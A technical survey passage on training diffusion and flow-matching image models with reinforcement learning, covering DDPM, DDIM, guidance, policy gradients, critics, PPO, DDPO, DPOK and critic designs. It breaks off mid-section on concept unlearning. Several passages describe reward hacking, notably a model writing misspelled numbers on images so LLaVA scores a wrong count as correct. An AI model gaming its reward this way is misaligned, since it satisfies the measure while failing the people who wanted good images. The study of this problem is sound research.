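# Diffusion models as their own value functions: reinforcement learning and steering for image and video generation

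## How diffusion models generate images and how rewards can train them

A diffusion model is a neural network that generates images, video or other data by starting from random noise and removing the noise in many small steps. Developers first train the model to imitate a large collection of captioned pictures, so that it can turn a written prompt into an image. A pretrained model may still draw four cups when the prompt specified three, or garble the lettering on a shop sign. Since 2023, several research groups have added a second phase of training to reduce such errors. The model generates images, a program scores them, and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from a numerical reward) makes high-scoring images more likely.

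A diffusion model may take 50 steps to make one image, but only the finished image gets a reward. Working out how much each step contributed to that reward is called credit assignment. One remedy is a critic, a second network that predicts the final reward from an unfinished image. Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, propose making the critic from a copy of the diffusion model itself. Judging that idea and its rivals requires knowing how denoising works and how reinforcement learning turns a reward that comes only at the end into a training signal.

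### Adding noise and taking it away

Most current image models work on latents, which are smaller arrays of numbers, instead of pixels. A separate network, the encoder, compresses each training image into a latent, and a matching decoder turns latents back into pixels. To generate an image, the diffusion model denoises a latent, and the decoder runs once, after the denoising has finished. A partly denoised latent is called a noisy latent. Programs that score pictures take pixels as input, so they cannot score a noisy latent directly.

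Training begins by spoiling clean latents on purpose. Write $x_0$ for a clean latent, $\epsilon$ for an array of standard Gaussian noise of the same shape, and $t$ for the timestep, the number that fixes how much noise is present. The noisy latent is a weighted mixture of the two:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The schedule $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ grows. At 0.5, image and noise have the same weight (about 0.71 each). At 0.01, the image's weight is 0.1 and the array looks like static. Because the formula gives the noisy array at any noise level directly, training doesn't have to add the noise step by step.

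Ho, Jain and Abbeel built the standard recipe on this mixture in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020), usually shortened to DDPM. The training program draws a random image, a random timestep and random noise, mixes them, and gives the result to the network, which has to predict the noise. The loss is the squared error $\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,y)-\epsilon\|^2$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $y$ for the prompt. A noise prediction is also a guess at the clean latent, since one can solve the mixture for it:

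$$\hat x_0 = \frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,y)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

This guess is poor early in the process. Many different pictures are compatible with nearly pure static, and a network trained to minimize squared error outputs roughly their average, which is blurry.

How to generate from a noise predictor is less obvious, as Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, remark. DDPM starts from pure noise and repeatedly draws a slightly cleaner latent from a Gaussian distribution:

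$$x_{t-1} \sim \mathcal N\big(\mu_\theta(x_t,t,y),\ \sigma_t^2 I\big)$$

The mean $\mu_\theta$ is computed from the noise prediction, and the variance $\sigma_t^2$ can be a fixed constant for each timestep. *Tackling the Generative Learning Trilemma with Denoising Diffusion GANs* (2021) explains in an appendix that the step can be read as the network guessing $x_0$ and the sampler then drawing $x_{t-1}$ from the distribution it would have if that guess were right. The sampler adds fresh noise at every step except the last. The sequence of latents from pure noise to finished sample is called the denoising trajectory.

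DDPM sampling is slow. Dhariwal and Nichol used 250 steps for their main image models and 1,000 for some others, each step with a full pass through the network. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, found a family of samplers (DDIM) that use the same trained network and produce good samples 10 to 50 times faster. In its usual form a DDIM step is

$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,y)$$

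At each step, the sampler estimates the clean latent, then adds back the noise the network has just predicted, at a slightly lower level. It adds no new randomness, so the starting noise alone determines the finished image. This deterministic sampler is DDIM with its variance set to zero. The variance setting becomes important when rewards are used.

The backbone, the large pretrained network that makes the predictions, comes in two main designs. A UNet shrinks the latent through a stack of convolutional layers, enlarges it again, and directly links layers of equal resolution. A diffusion transformer cuts the latent into patches and processes them as a sequence of tokens. Liang and colleagues test their method on both designs. They sample Stable Diffusion 1.5, a UNet, with 50 DDIM steps and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a diffusion transformer, with 40.

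### Flow matching

Stable Diffusion 3.5 belongs to a newer family, flow-matching models, which predict a velocity where DDPM predicts noise. Let $x_0$ again be a clean latent, let $x_1$ be pure Gaussian noise, and let $t$ run continuously from 0 to 1. The training program mixes the two along a straight line:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1, \qquad v = x_1 - x_0$$

The velocity $v$ is the direction from data to noise, and for any one pair it stays constant along the line. The network $v_\theta(x_t,t,y)$ learns to predict it by regression. To generate a sample, the sampler starts at $t=1$ and steps back toward $t=0$. The simplest update, an Euler step, is $x_{t-\Delta t} = x_t - \Delta t\, v_\theta(x_t,t,y)$. The predicted velocity also gives an estimate of the clean latent, $\hat x_0 = x_t - t\,v_\theta$. Many papers, including *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (Nahim, Khan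 and Ju, 2026), put noise at 0 and data at 1. This reverses the sign of the velocity, which is easy to miss when comparing formulas.

The paths are only roughly straight, because lines from many different pairs pass near the same point and the network can only learn the average velocity there. If every path were perfectly straight, one step would be enough. Nahim and colleagues report that one to five steps often suffice for generating robot actions, though the image models in this field still take dozens. Flow matching is mathematically close to DDPM, since with Gaussian noise, flow matching and diffusion amount to two ways of writing the same continuous process. This report uses "diffusion model" for both unless the difference matters.

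The difference does matter for adding randomness to sampling. The Euler rule above and the DDIM step are both deterministic, but a flow model has no built-in noise setting to increase.

### Guidance, with and without a classifier

Before researchers trained image models on rewards at scale, they could already steer a finished model towards a goal during sampling. Dhariwal and Nichol trained a classifier on noisy images to estimate the probability $p(c\mid x_t)$ that a half-denoised image would belong to class $c$. At every denoising step they computed the gradient of $\log p(c\mid x_t)$ with respect to the image, which gives the small change in the pixels that would most increase the classifier's confidence, and shifted the mean of the next Gaussian by $s\,\sigma_t^2$ times that gradient. The results depended heavily on the scale $s$. On a model trained without class labels, a scale of 1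 brought the classifier to about 50% confidence in images that plainly did not show the intended class, and the Fréchet inception distance (a measure of how far generated images lie from real ones, lower being better) rose from 26.2 without guidance to 33.0. A scale of 10 reduced the distance to 12.0 but made the images less diverse, as recall, the share of real images that the model's output covers, fell from 0.63 to 0.44. Steering by value estimate uses the same procedure but replaces the classifier with a critic, so that the gradient points towards a higher predicted reward.

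*Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) raises two objections to classifier guidance. First, the classifier has to be trained on noisy images, which rules out most existing classifiers. Second, following a classifier's gradient resembles an adversarial attack, in which an image is altered imperceptibly until a classifier mislabels it, so part of the measured gain might come from fooling classifier-based metrics. Both objections apply equally to a network that predicts rewards.

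Their alternative, classifier-free guidance (CFG), trains one network to work both with and without the prompt, by blanking out the prompt in a random fraction of the training examples. When sampling, the network makes both predictions at each step and exaggerates the difference:

$$\tilde\epsilon = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,y) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)$$

Here $\varnothing$ is the blank prompt and $w$ is the guidance strength. When both predictions are exact, their difference is proportional to the gradient of the implicit classifier that Bayes' rule would give for the prompt. Raising $w$ again improves quality but reduces diversity, and each step requires two network evaluations. Software often states the strength as $1+w$, so a "CFG scale of 1" means no guidance. Liang and colleagues train and test with that setting in their main experiments, so their baseline scores come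 from unguided models.

### Denoising as a series of decisions

Reinforcement learning needs a decision-maker, and the denoising process supplies one if each step counts as a decision. Number the decisions $k = 0, 1, 2, \dots$ in the order in which they happen, so that $k$ goes up while the noise level goes down. The state before decision $k$ consists of the current noisy latent, its timestep and the prompt:

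$$s_k = (x_{t_k},\, t_k,\, y)$$

The action $a_k$ is the model's prediction of noise or velocity, which the sampler's update rule turns into the next state. The reward is zero after every decision except the last. After the last decision, the decoder produces the image and the scoring program scores it, and that score is the reward $R$ for the entire trajectory. Because the diffusion model chooses the actions, it is called the policy or actor, written $\pi_\theta(a_k\mid s_k)$.

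Liang and colleagues use this set-up. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) defines the action slightly differently, as the next latent $x_{t-1}$, which makes it easier to see where probabilities come from. The sampler draws $x_{t-1}$ from a Gaussian around $\mu_\theta$, so each possible value has a probability density, whereas the network's prediction is a fixed function of its input and has only a trivial probability.

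And probabilities are what the training needs. The workhorse here is the policy gradient, which raises the probability of actions that led to good outcomes and lowers it for actions that led to bad ones. In its plainest form,

$$g = \mathbb E\Big[\sum_k \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_k\mid s_k)\; R\Big]$$

The expectation is an average over images the model has just generated. The formula does not use the derivative of $R$, so the scoring program can be a black box. The method therefore works as readily with a text recognizer or an object counter as with a neural network.

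It does require $\log\pi_\theta$ for every step. Black and colleagues point out that the exact likelihood of a finished image under a diffusion model is intractable, whereas the likelihood of one Gaussian step is elementary:

$$\log \pi_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid s_k) = -\frac{\|x_{t-1}-\mu_\theta(x_t,t,y)\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2} + \text{const}$$

If the image scored well, the gradient moves the mean $\mu_\theta$ towards the latent that the sampler happened to draw, and if it scored badly, away from it. Deterministic DDIM sets $\sigma_t$ to zero, which makes the formula divide by zero. Each state then has exactly one possible successor, so there is no density to differentiate and no variation among steps to learn from. Choosing a variance above zero fixes this for DDIM, but the problem is harder to fix in flow models. One can in principle compute the likelihood of a deterministic flow by solving its differential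 equation and tracking how volumes stretch along the way, but Nahim and colleagues describe this as computationally demanding and unstable in high dimensions. A common remedy is to add noise to the flow's sampler, so that each step becomes a Gaussian draw.

### Value, advantage and the critic

The plain policy gradient weights every step by the same number $R$. If an image scored well, all 50 steps get equal credit, including any that made it worse. These errors cancel over enough images, but the number needed can be very large. The variance of the estimate grows with the length of the trajectory because the effect of each action is mixed with the effects of all the others (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015, *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*).

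A value function reduces this noise. It gives the final reward to expect from a given state, if the current policy carries on from there:

$$V(s_k) = \mathbb E[R \mid s_k]$$

For a diffusion model, $V$ is the average score the finished image will get, given the prompt and the current half-denoised latent. Nobody knows $V$ exactly, so a network called the critic learns to approximate it from trajectories with known outcomes. The advantage of an action is the expected reward after taking it minus the expected reward before, $A(s_k,a_k) = Q(s_k,a_k) - V(s_k)$, where $Q$ is the expected reward given both state and action. Using $A$ in place of $R$ leaves the average gradient unchanged and removes much of its variance. Training then makes actions more likely if they led to better results than expected and less likely if they led to worse ones.

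The advantage has to be estimated too. The most direct way compares the critic's predictions before and after a step. This is the temporal-difference (TD) residual:

$$\delta_k = r_k + \gamma V(s_{k+1}) - V(s_k)$$

Here $r_k$ is the reward received at step $k$ (zero except at the end), the value after the last step counts as zero, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards lying further in the future. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), the subject of the paper by Schulman and colleagues, adds up the residuals from step $k$ onwards with geometrically falling weights:

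$$\hat A_k = \delta_k + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{k+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{k+2} + \dots$$

A made-up trajectory shows what $\lambda$ does. Suppose that generating an image takes four decisions, that the image passes a pass-or-fail test at the end, so $R=1$, and that $\gamma=1$. The critic's estimates of the chance of passing, one before each decision, were 0.30, 0.35, 0.80 and 0.75.

| Decision | Value before it | Advantage, λ = 0 | Advantage, λ = 0.5 | Advantage, λ = 1 |
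| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.80 | −0.05 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With $\lambda=0$ the advantage is the change in the critic's prediction, so nearly all the early credit goes to decision 2, where the chance of passing jumped. This setting can single out individual decisions most precisely, but only if the critic is accurate. With $\lambda=1$ the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving $R - V(s_k)$, the actual outcome minus the prediction at that point. Decision 1, which hardly changed the chance of passing, now gets slightly more credit than decision 2. Schulman and colleagues show that the $\lambda=1$ estimate introduces no bias however bad the critic is, but has high variance. Smaller values of $\lambda$ lower the variance but let the critic's errors bias the gradient.

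Any discount $\gamma$ below 1 biases the estimate, even when the critic is perfect. In a 50-step trajectory whose only reward comes at the end, $\gamma=0.99$ would credit the first decision with about 61% of that reward.

Liang and colleagues set $\gamma=\lambda=1$ throughout, reasoning that denoising trajectories are short and the reward arrives at the end. Their critic is therefore a state-dependent baseline. The advantage at each step is the final reward minus the critic's prediction at that step, and the critic's estimates for later states don't enter it. Identifying which decisions mattered requires averaging over many trajectories.

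### Keeping the updates small

Generating images is costly, so one would like to take several gradient steps on each batch. After the first step, however, the batch no longer comes from the current policy, and repeated steps on stale data can wreck the model. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced the remedy that much of this field has adopted. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) tracks how far each action's probability has moved since the batch was generated,

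$$\rho_k(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_k\mid s_k)}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(a_k\mid s_k)},$$

and maximizes a clipped objective:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb E\Big[\min\big(\rho_k \hat A_k,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_k,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_k\big)\Big]$$

When an action has a positive advantage, raising its probability increases the objective only until the ratio reaches $1+\varepsilon$. When the advantage is negative, lowering its probability increases the objective only until the ratio reaches $1-\varepsilon$. If an update has moved a probability in the wrong direction, for example by making a good action less likely, the minimum selects the unclipped term, which still has a gradient, so training can correct the mistake.

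Schulman and colleagues compared the variants on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. With no limit on the updates, the average score was −0.39, worse than random. With clipping at $\varepsilon=0.2$, it was 0.82. They also tried penalizing the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ, between the old and new policies. The best of those runs reached 0.74. The value 0.2 does not suit image models. Liang and colleagues clip at $10^{-5}$ for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and $10^{-4}$ for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

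PPO's clipping limits each update, but hundreds of small updates can still move a model very far from where it began. KL regularization, as the term is used for image models, discourages this drift by penalizing the distance between the trained model and the original pretrained one.

A critic is a second large network to train and store, so some methods don't use one. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) instead generates several images for the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each image's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result is the advantage for every step of that image's trajectory.

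### What the rewards measure

Five scoring programs recur in this literature, and Liang and colleagues use all of them. Three are neural networks that return a graded score.

CLIP is a pair of networks, one for text and one for images, that map both into a common space. Its reward is the cosine similarity between the positions of the prompt and the image in that space, so it measures whether the image broadly matches the text. HPSv2.1 (the Human Preference Score) is a reward model, a network trained on people's judgments to score finished outputs. Given a prompt and an image, it predicts how likely a person would be to prefer that image among several candidates. PickScore is a similar model, built on CLIP and trained on another large collection of human preferences.

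The other two rewards, which researchers call verifiable, check whether the image meets specific requirements and don't measure anything else in the picture. GenEval comes from a benchmark for composition, in which each prompt has a list of required objects, counts or colours. Object detectors examine the image, and the reward is 1 if it meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. If a prompt demands three blue cups, a picture with two blue cups and a green one gets a reward of 0, the same as a picture of a dog. The text-rendering reward uses optical character recognition (OCR), software that reads the lettering in an image, and equals the fraction of the required characters that the software finds. If the sign should read OPEN and the software finds only the first three letters, the reward is 0.75.

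The rewards use different scales. Before any reward training, and without classifier-free guidance, Stable Diffusion 1.5 averages 0.225 on CLIP, 0.173 on HPSv2.1, −1.09 on PickScore, 0.156 on GenEval (about one image in six passes) and 0.066 on OCR. A gain of 0.1 is therefore large on one measure and modest on another, and training on several rewards at once requires deciding how to weight them. GenEval's pass-or-fail reward is also the hardest to learn from, because most images score zero early in training and a zero doesn't show how close an image came to passing.

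All five are proxies for what people want from a picture, and training optimizes the proxy. Reward hacking occurs when the measured reward keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure stays flat or falls. For instance, a model that learns to place the right objects on an empty background passes GenEval but makes worse pictures.

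## Training on the final reward: DDPO, DPOK and the first critics

In May 2023 two groups independently showed that policy gradients could train Stable Diffusion on a reward computed from the finished image. Black and colleagues called their method denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO). *DPOK* (Fan, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) added a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model. Two members of the DPOK group had already tried policy gradients on small diffusion models, but only to make the images more realistic, with a discriminator network supplying the reward. DDPO and DPOK both give every denoising step the same final reward, a weakness that later work on critics tries to address.

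### The DDPO gradient

The aim is to raise the average reward $J(\theta)=\mathbb E[R]$ over prompts and generated images. The probability of a whole denoising trajectory is a product of Gaussian steps:

$$p_\theta(x_T,\dots,x_0\mid y) = p(x_T)\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,y)$$

The derivative of a probability equals the probability times the derivative of its logarithm. Applied to $J$, this gives the plain policy gradient:

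$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb E\big[R\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_T,\dots,x_0\mid y)\big] = \mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,y)\;R\Big]$$

The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the starting noise drops out because its distribution doesn't depend on the weights. For a Gaussian step one can go further. If the sampler draws $x_{t-1}=\mu_\theta+\sigma_t z_t$, where $z_t$ is fresh standard noise, then

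$$\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,y) = \frac{1}{\sigma_t}\Big(\frac{\partial\mu_\theta}{\partial\theta}\Big)^{\!\top} z_t$$

So each step's update is the random noise the sampler added at that step, multiplied by the final picture's reward. The formula doesn't measure whether that noise helped.

Black and colleagues tested two versions. One takes a single gradient step on each batch of 256 images before generating new images. The other splits the batch into four and takes four steps, correcting for the changed policy with PPO's probability ratios and a clip range of $10^{-4}$. The second did slightly better, probably because it took more steps for the same number of images.

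Black and colleagues mainly compared DDPO with reward-weighted regression (RWR), which treats generating an image as a single decision. RWR generates images, then trains on them with the ordinary diffusion loss, giving more weight to those with high rewards. It doesn't need the probability of each denoising step, but the loss only bounds the likelihood of an image, so RWR only approximately maximizes the reward. For the same number of reward computations, DDPO reached higher rewards on all three tasks where they compared the two. RWR also collected 10,000 images per round while DDPO collected 256, so part of the gap could have come from RWR training on images from an older version of the model. Collecting fewer images per round helped RWR up to a point, but it never matched DDPO.

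### Four rewards and what the model did with them

Image captions rarely mention file size, so a prompt can't ask for a small file, which made file size a good test. Black and colleagues fixed the resolution at 512 by 512 pixels and trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 once to make images that compress well as JPEGs and once to make images that compress badly. Another reward came from the LAION aesthetics predictor, a linear model on top of CLIP trained on 176,000 human ratings. The last reward measured agreement with the prompt. The vision-language model LLaVA described the image, and a text-similarity measure compared the description with the prompt.

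Models trained to produce small files dropped the background and smoothed what was left, while those trained to produce large files added sharp edges and fine noise. Training for aesthetics turned naturalistic pictures of animals into artistic drawings. In a comparison covering one prompt, "wolf", and 50 images, this training raised the average aesthetic score from 5.95 to 6.63 after 20,000 reward computations. Universal guidance, which leaves the model fixed and follows the reward's gradient during sampling, reached 6.14 and took almost two minutes per image, compared with four seconds for the trained model.

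Each prompt in the agreement task, such as "a dolphin riding a bike", combined one of 45 animals with one of three activities. The pretrained model never succeeded at the dolphin prompt, and training on that prompt alone would probably have failed because no image would have earned a useful reward. The model improved on it because it was also learning from easier prompts. Some of the improvement carried over to animals outside the training list and to new activities such as taking an exam. In the aesthetic task, the improvement transferred strongly to unseen animals but less so to everyday objects such as toasters.

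Nearly all the images in the agreement task also became cartoon-like, although no part of the reward directly favored that style. Black and colleagues suggest that pictures of animals doing human things may be mostly cartoons in the pretraining data, or that LLaVA may recognize simple drawings more easily. The second explanation would be a mild case of reward hacking.

With enough training on incompressibility, the model stopped drawing recognizable things and produced noise. When prompts asked for a specific number of animals, it learned to write the number on the picture. One image has the words "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles, and the lettering was enough for LLaVA to score the image as showing six. Black and colleagues had no general remedy, so they looked through the saved versions of each model and picked the last one before the images began to deteriorate.

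### DPOK's penalty for drifting away

Fan and colleagues tried to limit this drift during training. Ideally, one would penalize the KL divergence between the finished images of the trained model and those of the pretrained model. That divergence has no usable formula, for the same reason that the likelihood of an image has none. Fan and colleagues show that the divergences of the individual steps, added up, can never be smaller than it:

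$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x_0\mid y)\,\|\,p_{\text{pre}}(x_0\mid y)\big)\ \le\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb E_{x_t\sim p_\theta}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x_t,y)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{pre}}(\cdot\mid x_t,y)\big)\Big]$$

Different trajectories can end in the same picture, so the divergence between trajectories is at least as large as the divergence between pictures. Each term on the right is easy to compute because both steps are Gaussians with the same fixed variance. Their divergence is $\|\mu_\theta-\mu_{\text{pre}}\|^2/2\sigma_t^2$, the scaled squared distance between the two predicted means. DPOK maximizes a weighted reward minus a weighted sum of these distances.

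The training gradient only approximates the gradient of that objective. Changing one step also changes the latents that later steps start from, which changes the later penalties. Fan and colleagues leave this effect out because it takes a lot of computation, and report that the simpler version works well.

DPOK trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on ImageReward, a reward model built from human judgments, with a separate model for each of four prompts. For comparison, it also trained models by supervised learning on 20,000 reward-weighted images from the original model, the same number that the reinforcement-learning runs generated. The reinforcement-learning models scored higher on ImageReward, and eight human raters preferred them for both prompt agreement and image quality. On the prompt "A green colored rabbit", training without the KL penalty led to garish colours and unnatural shapes. On "Four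 roses", the original model tended to generate bottles, because the phrase is also the name of a whiskey. After training, it generated flowers, and its ImageReward score rose from −0.52 to 1.12.

Black and colleagues then trained a single DDPO model on the same four kinds of prompt without any KL penalty, and it beat DPOK's published scores on all of them. This doesn't show that the penalty is useless, because they used a learning rate 30 times higher and took DPOK's numbers from the DPOK paper, which gives them for only one point in training. In their own curves for "four wolves in the park", the aesthetic score, which was not the training reward, began to fall within 25,000 reward computations. Training without the penalty did no harm at first, but the experimenters had to decide when to stop. Black and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that a KL penalty may have little more effect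 than stopping early.

### Why one reward for 50 steps gives a noisy gradient

A made-up example shows how noisy the DDPO gradient can be. Suppose a model takes 50 steps and its images score 5 on average. At each step $k$, the noise is a single standard Gaussian number $z_k$, which adds $0.1\,z_k$ to the score $R$. The correct gradient for each step is 0.1, in units of that step's noise. The estimate from one image, $R\,z_k$, averages 0.1 but has a standard deviation of about 5.

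Most of this comes from the average score of 5. An image with a score of 5 pushes every step strongly towards the noise it drew, whether that noise was good or bad. The rest comes from the other 49 steps, whose noise raises or lowers the reward independently of step $k$. It takes about 2,550 images to bring the standard error down to 0.1, the size of the gradient.

Subtracting a number from the reward before multiplying greatly reduces how many images are needed for the same precision. The table compares the number of images needed when we subtract nothing, the average reward, or the exact expected reward given the noise drawn so far, which is what a perfect critic would predict.

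| Step | Nothing subtracted | Average score subtracted | Perfect critic subtracted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2,551 | 51 | 51 |
| 25 | 2,551 | 51 | 27 |
| 50 | 2,551 | 51 | 2 |

The critic's benefit over the average grows along the trajectory because the critic removes the effect of earlier steps on the reward. It can't remove the randomness of later steps, so at step 1 it does no better than the average in this example. In a real model, the starting noise also affects the reward, and a critic could take that into account.

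The subtracted number is called a baseline. It may depend on the state in any way at all without changing the average gradient. For a fixed state $s_k$ and any baseline $b(s_k)$,

$$\mathbb E\big[b(s_k)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_k\mid s_k)\big] = b(s_k)\int\nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(a\mid s_k)\,da = b(s_k)\,\nabla_\theta\,1 = 0$$

The probabilities of all possible actions add up to 1 whatever the weights are, so their total can't change. Vysotskyi, Kohut and colleagues (2026), in *Critic-Guided Reinforcement Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion*, write out this proof for the denoising process. The proof requires a baseline that doesn't depend on the action just drawn. The expected reward approximates the best possible baseline, which also gives more weight to outcomes with large gradients. Vysotskyi and colleagues, like Fan and colleagues, call the expected reward itself the best.

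In the made-up example, most of the benefit comes from subtracting the plain average, which DDPO already does in practice. Black and colleagues keep a running mean and standard deviation of the rewards for each prompt, then subtract the mean from each reward and divide by the standard deviation. They liken this to a value baseline. A learned critic therefore has to improve on a simple per-prompt average, and it could do so mainly in the later steps.

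### The critic in DPOK

An appendix to DPOK describes such a critic. A network $\hat V(x_t,y)$ takes a noisy latent and the prompt, and learns by squared error to predict the reward that the finished image received:

$$\mathbb E\Big[\big(R-\hat V(x_t,y)\big)^2\Big]$$

The squared error is smallest when the network outputs the true value of that latent. Training then multiplies each step's gradient by $R-\hat V(x_t,y)$ instead of $R$. Fan and colleagues don't describe the network's architecture.

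On the single prompt "A dog on the moon", adding the critic raised the final ImageReward score from 0.86 to 1.51, while the aesthetic score stayed almost the same (5.57 and 5.60). The critic also sped up training on 183 prompts from DrawBench, a set of difficult test prompts. With it, average ImageReward rose from 0.13 to 0.58 on those prompts and from 0.22 to 0.55 on 104 captions from the MS-COCO photo collection. Aesthetic scores rose slightly on both sets. All these scores are on the training prompts. A critic that takes noisy latents as input was already in use in this field in 2023, to reduce variance.

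### Denoising in continuous time

DDPO and DPOK fix the number of denoising steps before training starts. In *Score as Action*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that the gains in reward can depend on that number. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 with DDPO on one prompt, using 50 steps per image. After 60 rounds of training, the average ImageReward score rose by 0.046 for images made in 50 steps but by less than 0.016 for images made in 100 steps.

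Their alternative treats denoising as a continuous process and divides it into steps only when estimating gradients or making images. Let $\tau$ run from 0 at pure noise to $T$ at the finished image. The latent then follows a stochastic differential equation:

$$dX_\tau = \big[-f(\tau,X_\tau)+g^2(\tau)\,a_\tau\big]\,d\tau + g(\tau)\,dB_\tau$$

The functions $f$ and $g$ come from the noise schedule, and $dB_\tau$ is a small amount of fresh Gaussian noise. The action $a_\tau$ is the score function, which despite its name has nothing to do with rewards. It gives the direction in which a noisy latent's probability increases fastest. The score function equals the predicted noise divided by $-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$, so a pretrained diffusion model already supplies this direction, and training on rewards adjusts it.

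In continuous time, the advantage of a single action shrinks to zero, so a rate, usually written $q$, replaces it. If the model takes action $a$ for a very short time and then returns to its usual policy, $q(\tau,x,a)$ is the change in expected reward divided by the length of that time.

In *Reward-Directed Score-Based Diffusion Models via q-Learning*, Gao, Zha and Zhou (2025) build an actor-critic method on this quantity. Unlike the other methods here, it doesn't need a pretrained model. The reward combines the usual reward at the end with a running penalty for any difference between the action and the true score function of the data. The true score function is unknown, but it can be written as a ratio of two averages over the training data, so they estimate it from samples. A single sample per estimate was enough in their image experiment. They also prove that the best policy is a Gaussian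 with a known covariance, so the method only has to learn its mean.

DPOK's penalty keeps a model close to its pretrained version, including that version's faults, while the penalty used by Gao and colleagues keeps it close to the data. In their tests on a two-dimensional toy dataset, DDPO over-optimized the reward and drifted far from the data. DPOK did about as well as their method when the pretrained model was good, but much worse when it was poor. They report the same advantage over DPOK on CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small photographs. The advantage matters less for text-to-image models, where good pretrained networks exist.

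Zhao and colleagues do start from a pretrained model. In their version the only part of $q$ that depends on the action is

$$\tilde q(\tau,x,a) = g^2(\tau)\;a\cdot\frac{\partial V}{\partial x}(\tau,x)$$

An action is good if it moves the latent in a direction where the critic predicts a higher reward. Instead of computing the critic's gradient, one can compare its values at the current latent and at a point a little further along the action. These values of $\tilde q$ replace the advantage in a continuous version of PPO's clipped objective.

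This approach gives each step its own credit, but it relies on the critic far more than DPOK does. DPOK uses the true final reward in every update, so a poor critic only adds noise. Here the final reward reaches the model only through the critic's predictions, so errors in those predictions carry over into the training direction.

### A critic that looks at reconstructed images

Zhao and colleagues therefore took some care over the design of the critic. At the end of denoising, the value of an image is simply its reward, and they wanted the critic to satisfy this exactly. They also wanted to use the reward model they already had. Their critic has two parts:

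$$V(x_t,t,y) \approx \cos\!\Big(\frac{\pi t}{2T}\Big)\,\mathrm{RM}\big(\hat x_0(x_t,t,y),\,y\big) + \sin\!\Big(\frac{\pi t}{2T}\Big)\,F_\phi(x_t,t,y)$$

Here $t$ is again the noise level, with $t=0$ at the clean image. Zhao and colleagues count time in the other direction in most of the paper, but the cosine and sine meet the paper's condition only in this direction. The first part decodes the diffusion model's current guess at the clean latent and passes it to the frozen reward model RM. The second part, $F_\phi$, is a trainable correction. At $t=0$ the cosine is 1 and the sine is 0, so the critic returns exactly the reward.

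For Stable Diffusion 1.5 with ImageReward as the reward, the frozen part and the correction both use ImageReward's architecture, a vision-language network called BLIP with a small output layer. Training changes 30% of the BLIP parameters in the correction.

Zhao and colleagues compared several variants by their mean squared error in predicting the final reward. When the reward model and the correction network both took the noisy latent as input, the error was 2.63. Giving the reward model the reconstructed image instead reduced it to 0.67, so a reward model evidently predicts much better from an estimate of the finished image than from the noisy latent. Giving the correction network the reconstruction made almost no difference, whether the reward model used the latent (2.63 against 2.51) or the reconstruction (0.67 against 0.66). Changing to the cosine and sine weighting above reduced the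 error further, to 0.29.

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the average ImageReward score rose faster and more steadily than with a discrete-time baseline at the same 50 steps. After 20 epochs of training, the curves for images made in 25, 50 and 100 steps almost coincided, so the score no longer depended much on the number of steps. But ImageReward was also the training reward, so higher scores could reflect better images or more exploitation of the reward model. The method also differed from the baseline in both its policy update and its critic, which makes it hard to say how much the critic contributed.

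The KL penalty is similar in form to DPOK's. It integrates the squared difference between the trained and pretrained score functions over time. Zhao and colleagues present it as equal to the divergence between the two models' distributions of finished images. In general it is the divergence between their distributions of whole trajectories, which is only an upper bound on the divergence for finished images, as in DPOK's inequality.

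### A critic for removing concepts

Vysotskyi and colleagues instead used a critic to make a model forget how to draw something, by rewarding images in which it is absent. To remove cats, for example, they applied a classifier with 20 object classes to the finished image. The reward was the probability that the image was not a cat, scaled to between 0 and 10.

The critic $V_\phi$ learns by the same regression as DPOK's, summed over all timesteps of $N$ trajectories:

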